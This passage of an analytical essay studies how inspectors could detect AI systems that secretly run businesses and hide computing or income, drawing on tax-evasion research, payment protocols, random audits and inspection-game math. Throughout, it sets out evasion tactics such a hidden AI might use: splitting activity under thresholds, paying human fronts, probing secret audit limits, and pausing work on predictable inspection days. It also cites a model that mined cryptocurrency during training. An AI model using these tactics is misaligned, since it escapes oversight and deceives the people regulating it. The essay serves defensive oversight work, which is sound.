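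The reports also had gaps. Companies such as PayPal had to report a business only if it received more than $20,000 in a year through more than 200 payments, and payments to parties outside the United States were exempt. A threshold for each account encourages businesses to split payments among accounts to stay under it, just as a threshold for each computing job encourages developers to split up jobs.

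### When both sides gain from the lie

A buyer who leaves a $10,000 purchase out of its books gives up a deduction worth $1,900 at the Chilean rate, so it should want at least that much to stay silent, plus something for the risk. An ordinary supplier saves only $1,900 in tax by hiding the sale, so it would lose money by paying the buyer. An AI system that would have to shut down if an inspector discovered its true size might pay $3,000. The deduction removes the profit from tax evasion between firms, but a supplier with a stronger reason to hide can still pay the buyer enough.

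Employers and employees can both save tax when part of a wage goes unrecorded, so their interests aren't opposed to begin with. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016), in *Why can modern governments tax so much?*, ask why employers' reports work at all. In their model, third-party reports are useless if everyone can collude without friction. Collusion becomes fragile when a firm has accurate internal records and many employees who have seen them. One of them may let the true figures slip to an inspector, fall out with the boss, have moral objections, or want a government reward for whistleblowers.

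Suppose each informed employee has a 1% chance of revealing the records in any year, independently of the others. A firm with five informed employees has a 5% chance of exposure each year. With 50 the chance is 39%, and with 500 it is over 99%. The records matter as much as the number of employees, because without them an inspector has only one person's claim against another's.

The Chilean letters offer some support. Small firms responded more than large ones, as they would if they had been evading more. But Pomeranz calculates that almost two thirds of the difference could be because small firms sell more to consumers, and she warns against relying on the exact fraction.

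A business run by copies of an AI system might employ very few people, or none. The copies could report it, but copies with the same weights are likely to make the same choice, so a thousand of them may be hardly more likely to produce a whistleblower than one. However, each additional copy adds another chance of accidentally revealing the business, as with the usernames on the German wiki. The business will also have suppliers, customers or lenders who know part of what it does. Kleven and colleagues point out that a firm shares information with more of these outsiders as it grows.

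### Traces that a business needs

A hidden actor sometimes leaves an accurate trace because something it wants depends on that trace. A Greek dentist who earned €36,000 but declared €20,000 could borrow against the full €36,000 only if the bank believed the higher figure.

*Measuring Income Tax Evasion Using Bank Credit* (Artavanis, Morse and Tsoutsoura, 2016) estimated undeclared income from the loan applications that one of Greece's eight large banks received from 2003 to 2009. The bank checked each applicant's declared income against their tax return, then raised it to its own estimate of what people in that industry actually earned, based on years of repayment data. Self-employed applicants spent an average of 78% of their declared income on debt payments. In law, medicine and several other fields, the figure was near or above 100%.

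Artavanis and colleagues first worked out how the bank's lending depended on income among wage earners, whose employers report their pay. They then calculated how much a self-employed person would have to earn to receive the credit the bank had given them. They estimated that true income was 1.75 to 1.84 times declared income, which means 43–45% of true income went undeclared, or about €28 billion in 2009.

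The estimate would be too high if the bank had lent more freely to the self-employed for some other reason. Artavanis and colleagues checked default rates and concluded that this didn't explain the result. The bank also had good reason to estimate incomes accurately, because it would lose money if it overestimated a customer's income and lose business if it underestimated it. It also promoted loan officers based on the volume of loans that customers were repaying. A buyer under value-added tax, by contrast, would benefit from exaggerating its purchases.

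If tax inspectors began to read loan files, people hiding income could avoid detection by not borrowing. They would then have to go without the loan, which matters a lot to a family that wants a house but not to someone with plenty of savings. The method also works better for whole professions than for one dentist, whose large loan might have an innocent explanation.

Courts don't generally accept an AI system as a party to a contract, so an AI system that trades would need a person or company to sign for it, open its bank account and pass the bank's identity checks. If legislatures granted the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, an AI system could sue a customer who didn't pay, but it would have to tell the court about the sale.

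Spreading activity across many small businesses makes it harder to build a reputation. A customer placing a $1 million order usually wants to see that the supplier has handled large orders before. A thousand businesses with a few hundred dollars of sales each can't show that, even if one AI system runs them all. To win the order, the system would have to reveal that the businesses belong together, which is what an inspector is trying to find out.

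None of this applies to an AI system that sells cheap services for payment in advance. Few customers check a supplier's history before paying $5 for a translation. Such a business could grow large through many small sales, without borrowing money or being involved in a lawsuit. An inspector would have to rely on payment records to find it.

### Records that already exist

Hidden actors can prepare only for tests they foresee. Greek borrowers who filled in loan applications in 2003 had no reason to think economists would later compare their debts with their tax returns. By the time anybody counted how many Colombian families fell on each side of the eligibility cutoff, officials had already recorded the invented ones and could no longer make the numbers look smoother.

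An AI system might foresee more tests than a municipal official would, but it would still have to choose which ones to prepare for. A record that passes one test may fail another, as happened to some of the cryptocurrency exchanges. Old records also help inspectors because a hidden actor who learns of a new method can't go back and alter them, provided somebody else has kept them.

Public ledgers are an extreme case of records that are hard to falsify. Bitcoin and many other cryptocurrencies keep a list of every transfer, which anyone can read and which is practically impossible to rewrite because thousands of computers hold copies. The list contains addresses instead of names, but if an exchange that has checked a customer's identity later links that customer to an address, an inspector can trace the money back through years of transfers.

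A public ledger proves that money moved from one address to another, but not why it moved or whether both addresses have the same owner. It also omits trades between customers of one exchange, which the exchange can settle in its own books. A public ledger of bitcoin transfers would have been little help in identifying the fake trades at the exchanges that faked most of their trading volume.

### Signed payments

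Payment companies have begun to build records for AI agents so they can determine who is liable when an agent buys the wrong thing. These records could also help an inspector.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains how version 0.2 works when the customer is absent. Suppose a customer wants an agent to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The customer electronically signs that limit, together with a public key that identifies the agent. When the agent finds the shoes, the shop signs a description of the order, and the agent signs its acceptance with the matching private key. Both the order and the payment authorisation include a code computed from the shop's description, so the code would no longer match if anyone later changed the price.

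The process records who authorized the agent, which key it used, what it bought and how it paid. The shop can keep the details of the goods, while the card network and other payment companies can keep the payment details. It helps that the parties have different interests. For example, if the customer later denies ordering the goods, the shop will want to prove otherwise.

AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the records or how an investigator could retrieve them, and it doesn't yet cover an agent that passes its authority to another agent. It also allows one organisation to fill every role in a transaction, including the shop and the payment company. The signatures would still show that nobody had altered the record afterwards, but no independent party would have confirmed that it was accurate to begin with.

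Visa introduced a different scheme in October 2025. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that an approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against the agent's public key. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, Visa vets agents before it gives them keys. Visa has also been working with the cryptocurrency company Coinbase to make the scheme compatible with x402, a protocol for payments over the web.

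A hidden actor can decline to enrol, but its unsigned purchases may then stand out more. Suppose honest agents run 10,000 of a shop's accounts and a hidden AI system runs 100. A test that recognised software perfectly would flag all 10,100, and only 1% would belong to the hidden system. If 95% of the honest agents signed their requests and the shop set them aside, 600 accounts would remain, and one in six would be hidden. That gain depends on nearly all honest agents signing. It is too early to expect this, because the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for online authentication, announced only in April that it would develop common standards based partly on AP2, and its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes that work as still in progress.

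### Borrowed names

In its account of AP2 for developers, PayPal explains that accountability rests with a real-world party, such as the user, the shop or the card issuer, and not with the agent. This makes sense for an honest agent, but a hidden AI system could pay a person to sign as its customer. Every entry in the record would then be accurate, because the person did authorise the agent to buy the goods. The record would omit only that the person was following the AI system's instructions.

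Shell companies, which have no real business of their own, cause a similar problem because a bank may know which company owns an account without knowing who controls the company. Public registers of company owners often don't settle the question, because they rely on what the companies report.

Holding assets in other people's names is risky for a hidden AI system. Someone who legally owns $1 million on its behalf could keep the money, and the AI system couldn't go to court without revealing itself. If it divided the money among 50 people, each could steal only $20,000, but any of the 50 might talk. They would have little to tell an inspector, though, if they believed they worked for an ordinary foreign company.

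### Comparing the signals

The table compares these records with the physical and behavioural signals. The last column gives the smallest activity that each can show when the hidden actor has done little to defeat it. Several documents can show a single payment, far less than a satellite can detect, but many of them depend on someone a hidden actor could pay, deceive or replace.

| Signal | Who controls the reading | What faking or avoiding it costs | Can an inspector recheck it later? | Smallest activity it can show |
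|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of new chips | A few chip manufacturers | Help from inside one of them | Yes, from production records | One chip, but not who uses it |
| Satellite images | The satellite's operator | Disguising the site, or running many small ones | Yes, in stored images | A site of about 10 MW |
| Electricity records | The electricity company | A private power supply | Yes, while the company keeps its readings | A few kilowatts, but even 100 kW looks like ordinary business |
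| Behaviour of accounts | The shop, bank or website | Learning human habits, and extra activity as cover | Yes, including with new tests | Usually hundreds or thousands of actions added together |
| Buyers' purchase records | The business customer | The buyer's lost deduction, plus payment for the risk | Yes, in an audit | One invoice, but not sales to consumers |
| Card-payment reports | The payment company | Giving up customers who pay by card | Yes | One payment, unless a reporting threshold applies |
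| Loan files | The bank | Going without the loan | Yes, as in Greece | The average hidden income of a profession; less reliable for one borrower |
| Public ledgers | No single party | Past entries can't be changed; hiding the owner takes accomplices or false identities | Yes, indefinitely | One transfer, without the owner's name |
| Signed agent payments | The shop and the payment companies | Someone willing to sign, who might steal or talk | Only if somebody keeps the records | One purchase by an enrolled agent |
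| Whistleblowers | Anyone who knows the secret | Paying for silence, or telling fewer people | Only if they have documents | Whatever the person saw |

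## How should an inspector act who expects to be studied?

An inspector who has chosen which records to compare must still decide how much to tell the public about the comparison. People who want to hide income will read whatever the inspector publishes, and so will honest people who want to know why they came under suspicion.

### The case for a secret method

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses many of its audits with a secret score. A formula called the Discriminant Index Function (DIF) scores each tax return, and a higher score means the return looks more worth examining, according to the IRS's *Disclosure of Official Information*. Under *Internal Revenue Code § 6103*, no law requires the government to reveal the standards it uses to select returns if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. The IRS (2019) concluded in internal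 legal advice that it could withhold DIF scores as well as the formula.

The usual defence of this secrecy is that taxpayers who knew they didn't meet the criteria could cheat more safely. Some recent theory supports it. Waizmann (2025), in *AI in Action*, models a firm whose algorithm learns from customers while they adapt to it. The algorithm eventually learns the policy that earns the firm the most in the long run if customers can't see which data it uses, but not if they can.

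The experiment in Kenya supported the same conclusion, since payment errors rose by 23% when people knew the formula. But the participants could change most of what the formula measured just by using their phones differently. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) argues that disclosure does harm only under fairly narrow conditions. The measure has to be loosely tied to what the inspector cares about, people have to be able to change it and find it worthwhile to do so, and the change has to lead to a wrong decision.

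One of their examples is a drug smuggler who buys plane tickets with cash at the last minute. If the police announced that they look for such tickets, the smuggler could pay by credit card two weeks ahead. But a card leaves a record, and smugglers may not know two weeks ahead when they need to fly. The warning sign could remain useful after the police announce it, because avoiding it would hurt the smuggler's business.

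By this reasoning, an inspector can safely reveal that a sealed electricity meter measures a data centre's power use, because the computing needs that power anyway. Revealing a list of odd phrases that one group of AI agents tends to use is less safe, because the agents could easily drop the phrases. Cofone and Strandburg mention a similar exception among human criminals, in which a gang's meeting place may be an excellent sign of drug dealing until the gang learns that the police are watching it.

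### What secrecy costs

An inspector who relies on a secret method also has to keep it secret, and using the method can reveal it. Suppose a tax office audits every firm whose score exceeds a fixed, secret limit. An AI system that ran 1,000 small firms with scores spaced evenly across the range would know the limit to within about a thousandth of that range after one round of audits. It would lose the firms above the limit, but it could then keep all its later firms below it.

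Innocent people learn much less about an inspector's methods than guilty people do. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) describes guidelines that told American highway police how to spot drug couriers. The signs included a single key on the keyring, fast-food bags and an air freshener. A drug ring whose drivers are caught can work out such signs and tell the next driver to clean the car. Most innocent travellers don't know that an air freshener looks suspicious.

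The police in this example can't keep their reasons secret for long, because American law requires them to document and explain why they arrested or searched someone. Anyone whose account an inspector freezes needs an explanation too. A shopkeeper who learns that the inspector found too much electricity use for the declared sales can show that a freezer broke down, but couldn't respond if told only that a secret score was too high.

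Mistakes in a secret method can also last longer, because fewer people can notice them. TIGTA, the Treasury office that audits the IRS, reported in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) that the IRS couldn't readily show whether its AI models chose audits better than its older methods. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the IRS's list of AI uses in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The list had 126 entries in June 2025, and the IRS withheld 65 of them from the public as sensitive or as research. The list also omitted several AI tools for building criminal cases. According to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*, an earlier GAO report found that the IRS hadn't finished documenting the models that select returns for its research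 audits.

Secrecy didn't necessarily cause these faults, but it meant that only a few official auditors could find them. One of them, TIGTA, could question the staff who ran the models, and it published its findings with the sensitive passages blacked out. An inspector of AI systems could partly solve the problem by giving a similar body full access without making the method public.

Inspectors may also have their own reasons for secrecy. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns that concerns about gaming can hide self-serving motives. Cofone and Strandburg note that a decision-maker can respond to gaming either by keeping a weak measure secret or by paying for a better one. They add that secrecy may suit the decision-maker even when society would gain from the better measure.

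Openness sometimes improves behaviour. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) identifies a broad set of conditions under which a firm gains by revealing its algorithm to users who will try to exploit it. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of borrowers who learn that paying debts on time raises their credit score. Those who start paying on time become safer borrowers. For hidden income, openness may improve reporting only where the inspector can measure it. The Ecuadorian firms that learned the tax authority's estimate of their revenue declared most of the missing revenue, then claimed extra costs that the authority couldn't check.

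### A public method and an unpredictable draw

An inspector can publish the method but choose at random whom to inspect and when. A hidden actor can read everything about this system and still not know whether an inspector will come on Tuesday. If a computer picks the date that morning, employees can't leak it in advance.

Choosing every firm with the same probability would waste most inspections on honest firms. An inspector who can visit 500 of 10,000 firms in a year might instead choose 400 at random from the 1,000 with the highest risk scores and 100 at random from the other 9,000. A high-scoring firm would then have a 40% chance of a visit and a low-scoring one a 1.1% chance. Firms would still gain by lowering their scores, but none could reduce its chance of a visit to zero.

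A random draw makes it easy for a corrupt inspector to target an enemy and blame chance. To prevent this, the inspector can choose a secret number and publish a code computed from it before the draw. The inspector then selects firms using both the secret number and the result of a later public lottery. After the inspections, the inspector reveals the number, and anyone can check it against the code and repeat the draw. The inspector can't choose which firms are selected, because nobody knew the lottery result when the code was published, and the firms can't predict the selection without the secret number.

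The law may not allow random checks in every setting. Bambauer and Zarsky note that the US Constitution prevents the police from stopping people at random to confuse criminals about what officers look for. Tax offices already audit some returns at random, but inspectors of computing sites or AI-run accounts might need new legal powers to check at random.

### When people can predict the inspection

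Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, studied American air-quality monitors that ran on a regular schedule, once every six days. Using satellite data, he found that the air was significantly worse on the other days. A press summary of his work, reproduced in Law in Action's *When the Cat's Away the Mice Pollute*, gives the difference as 1.6% and adds that between 30% and 50% of monitoring stations reported only every sixth day.

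An average based only on the monitored days would understate pollution by about 1.3%, a small error that could still matter for a county just above the legal limit. Zou found that the suppression was strongest when pollution was high and a city risked breaking the rules. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. According to the American Economic Association, the counties with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of mining or wood-product manufacturing.

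Much air pollution comes from sources that can't easily follow a monitoring schedule, such as traffic, but computing can stop and start within minutes. If an inspector visited a data centre every sixth day, an AI system could pause its hidden work on those days, lose a sixth of its output and never get caught. If the inspector instead came at random, with a one-in-six chance each day, the system would have a 16% chance of escaping inspection over ten days of hidden work and a 0.4% chance over 30.

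Two field experiments compared predictable and unpredictable enforcement. In one, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues had police in the Indian state of Rajasthan set up drink-driving checkpoints, either always at the same place or rotating among three places. Their 2019 paper, *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, found that the rotating checkpoints reduced accidents at night, while the fixed ones had no clear effect. Drivers evidently learned where the fixed checkpoints were and took other roads.

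*Slippery Fish* (Andres Gonzalez-Lira and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak, 2021) examines a ban in Chile on selling hake, an overfished species. Inspectors visited some markets on a predictable schedule and others at random times, and the researchers sent undercover shoppers to see who was still selling. Unpredictable visits reduced illegal sales more. Visiting more often backfired, because the sellers learned the inspectors' habits faster and hid the fish better.

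The Chilean result is a warning for anyone who inspects AI systems, because each visit gives the hidden actor an observation to learn from, and copies of a system can combine what they observe. An inspector who visits more often should therefore also vary what each visit covers, since random dates help little if the inspector always checks the same room.

### How likely detection has to be

An inspector can deter hiding without catching every hidden actor. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, quote an international treaty under which nuclear inspections are meant to deter "by the risk of early detection". How large that risk must be depends on the penalty.

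Avenhaus and Zamir work this out for the nuclear plant. Let the gain from hiding undetected be 1, the loss if caught $b$, and the loss to an honest actor from a false alarm $h$. The false-alarm probability is $\alpha$, and $\beta$ is the chance that a hidden actor escapes. An honest actor can expect to lose $h\alpha$ on average. A hidden actor gains 1 with probability $\beta$ and loses $b$ otherwise, which averages $\beta - (1-\beta)b$. Hiding doesn't pay if this is no better than honesty:

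$$\beta - (1-\beta)b \le -h\alpha$$

Solving for $\beta$ gives

$$\beta \le \frac{b-h\alpha}{1+b}$$

Suppose the loss from getting caught is nine times the gain from escaping detection, the loss from a false alarm equals that gain, and the false-alarm probability is 5%. A detection probability of 10.5% is then enough to deter a violation.

By using this figure, the inspector greatly reduces how much someone can hide by spreading it thinly across accounts. An actor willing to accept a 50% chance of detection could hide about 165 units in the 100 accounts that the inspector pooled. If the penalty is always nine times the gain, hiding is no longer worthwhile at about 39 units, where the detection probability reaches 10.5%.

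False alarms weaken deterrence because they penalize honest actors too. If a false alarm harmed an honest actor as much as a true alarm harms a hidden actor, the detection probability needed for deterrence would rise from 10.5% to 14.5%.

If inspections are rare, the penalty must be very heavy to deter firms from hiding income. For the firms with a 1.1% chance of a visit, it would have to be about 89 times the gain, even if inspectors found everything and never made a false accusation. Old records help because an inspector who finds hidden income this year can use them to penalise earlier years as well.

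Avenhaus and Zamir also show why an inspector might want to announce the test. If neither side can commit in advance, their game has no equilibrium in which the actor always behaves honestly. An inspector who was sure everyone was honest would know that every alarm was false and would do best to stop raising them. Hiding would then become worthwhile again. An inspector who must carry out a published number of inspections, for example because a law requires it, can't be tempted to stop. The commitment deters a hidden actor only if the actor knows about it, which is an argument for publishing the detection probability even if some details stay secret.

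### Would penalties deter an AI system?

There seems to be little direct evidence on whether penalties deter AI systems from hiding income, and the arguments point both ways.

An AI system pursuing a long-term goal needs money and computing power, which it would lose if an inspector confiscated its assets or shut it down. It might respond to penalties more reliably than people, who often misjudge small risks. If its copies shared information, they would all soon learn what had happened to one that got caught. Salib and Goldstein's case for letting AI systems own property relies on a similar point, that a system with property has more to lose from conflict.

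But an inspector can't collect more than the hidden actor has. If an AI system stands to gain $1 million and owns $500,000 that an inspector can seize, then $b$ is at most 0.5. Even without false alarms, the detection probability would have to be 67%. If the inspector can take only the hidden gain, $b$ is zero and only certain detection removes the incentive.

Copies also weaken penalties, because closing one of a system's 1,000 accounts might do the group little harm, however severe it looks for that account. To impose a serious penalty, the inspector has to prove that the accounts belong to the same system. A system that expects its developer to replace it next month may also have little to lose, and a system may not weigh penalties at all. ROME, the model that mined cryptocurrency during training, gave no sign of having compared the gain with the risk.

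Governments could instead penalise the people and companies an AI system depends on, such as its owner, the person who signs for its bank account, or a cloud company that ignores obvious signs. They could also require a deposit before an AI system may trade, so that it has something to lose from the first day. These measures seem more dependable than threatening the system itself, but they don't reach a hidden actor whose helpers are abroad or don't know whom they work for. An inspector can't count on a 10.5% detection probability to deter such an actor.

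### Ninety hidden actors and ten thousand innocent ones

When offenders are rare, even an accurate test can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose 100 of a million accounts belong to hidden actors, and a test flags 90% of those accounts and 1% of honest ones. It will flag about 90 hidden accounts and 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts will belong to a hidden actor.

An inspector should treat the first alarm as a reason to look again, not as a finding of guilt. The table shows what would happen if the inspector applied a second test to the flagged accounts, then a third to those still flagged. Each test is assumed to be as accurate as the first, with unrelated errors.

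| | Accounts tested | Hidden accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 1,000,000 | 90 | 9,999 |
| Second test | 10,089 | 81 | 100 |
| Third test | 181 | 73 | 1 |

The first test has to be cheap because it covers everyone, but the third could be a visit by a human inspector. Honest people should not suffer much before that third test. Quietly comparing bank records does not harm the account holder, whereas freezing an account might ruin a business.

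The later tests must use different evidence. If half of the 10,000 honest accounts failed the first test because of faulty electricity meters, a second test based on the same meters would flag them again. About 5,000 honest accounts would then reach the third stage instead of 100. Each extra stage also misses some of the hidden accounts, as happens when an inspector requires both satellite images and power records.

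The IRS already uses staged checks for some companies. A model called the Line Anomaly Recommender looks for unusual figures in corporate tax returns, and human reviewers then decide which returns are risky enough to pass on to examiners. TIGTA also describes a pilot of another model, for individual returns, that raised more tax for each hour of examination but led to more audits that changed nothing. The IRS hadn't decided whether to use it. An agency that looked only at revenue would count the pilot as a success, although it put more compliant taxpayers through an audit. (Some of those taxpayers may have hidden income that the examiners missed.)

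An inspector can also reduce false accusations by relying on deterrence. Suppose the readings follow a normal distribution and the inspector raises the limit in the first test until the detection probability falls from 90% to 15%. That would still deter an actor who loses nine times the gain if caught. The false-alarm probability would fall from 1% to about two in a million, so the inspector would flag around 15 of the 100 hidden accounts and two honest ones. In practice the number of honest ones would be less certain, because few inspectors know how often honest accounts produce such extreme readings. And if penalties don't deter the hidden actors, the other 85 will go on hiding undetected.

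### Setting the limit where people will move to it

An inspector who publishes a limit can expect some people to change their readings to stay under it. In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Moritz Hardt and colleagues treat this as a game in which the inspector moves first. The inspector publishes a rule for sorting people, who then decide whether changing their data is worth it. The inspector aims to find the rule that sorts people best after they have responded.

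Suppose the law allows a firm up to 100 units of computing. The inspector sees a reading of the firm's total, which the firm can lower at a cost of $1,000 per unit, and being flagged costs the firm $10,000. If the inspector flags readings above 100, a firm with 110 units will spend $10,000 to lower its reading to 100 and avoid the flag. If the inspector instead flags readings above 90, only firms with 100 units or fewer will find it worth lowering their readings to 90, so the rule flags every firm over the legal limit and no others, even though all the firms know the rule.

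That accuracy comes at the expense of honest firms. A firm with a legal 95 units has to spend $5,000 to lower its reading to 90, or else be flagged. The rule also depends on the inspector knowing how much it costs to change a reading. If an AI system can do it for $200 per unit, it can lower its reading by 50 and run 140 units without exceeding the limit of 90. Stopping it would require a limit of 50. Ordinary firms with between 60 and 100 units would then be flagged for legal activity because they couldn't afford to lower their readings enough.

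### Learning the wrong baseline

Björkegren and colleagues, who ran the experiment in Kenya, found in simulations that a model can swing back and forth without settling if it is refitted repeatedly on the latest data. An inspector who refits each year, instead of working out the responses in advance, runs that risk. Refitting can also make hiding part of the model's baseline for normal behavior.

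Suppose honest cafés declare $10 of sales for each kilowatt-hour of electricity they use, while cafés that hide sales declare $7. If 10% of cafés hide sales, the average is $9.70, and the cheats stand out because they are $2.70 below it. If hiding sales spreads to 60% of cafés, the average falls to $8.20. The cheats are now only $1.20 below the average, while the honest cafés are $1.80 above it. A model that scores cafés by their distance from the average would rate the honest ones as more suspicious.

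Some of the IRS's newer models could have this weakness. The DIF score relies on the results of the agency's random audits, but the newer model for individual returns uses no audit results. It learns how the lines of a return usually relate to one another from nearly all the returns for a given year. If enough taxpayers understated their income in the same way, the model could not detect that the usual pattern was false.

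TIGTA recommended using audit results to improve the newer models, and the IRS agreed. But audits of the returns a model picked can't show what it missed in the rest. Random audits can, if examiners are able to find what people hid, so the random selection that deters hidden actors also helps correct the baseline. Random audits cost money that agencies may not have. FedScoop reports that IRS officials expected a smaller enforcement staff to do fewer audits, which would leave less data for training the models.

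Audit results also arrive late. The corporate and partnership audits the IRS closed in fiscal year 2023 took more than a year on average, and the returns they covered were older still. An AI system that changed its hiding method every month would have changed it at least a dozen times before audit results on the first method reached the model.
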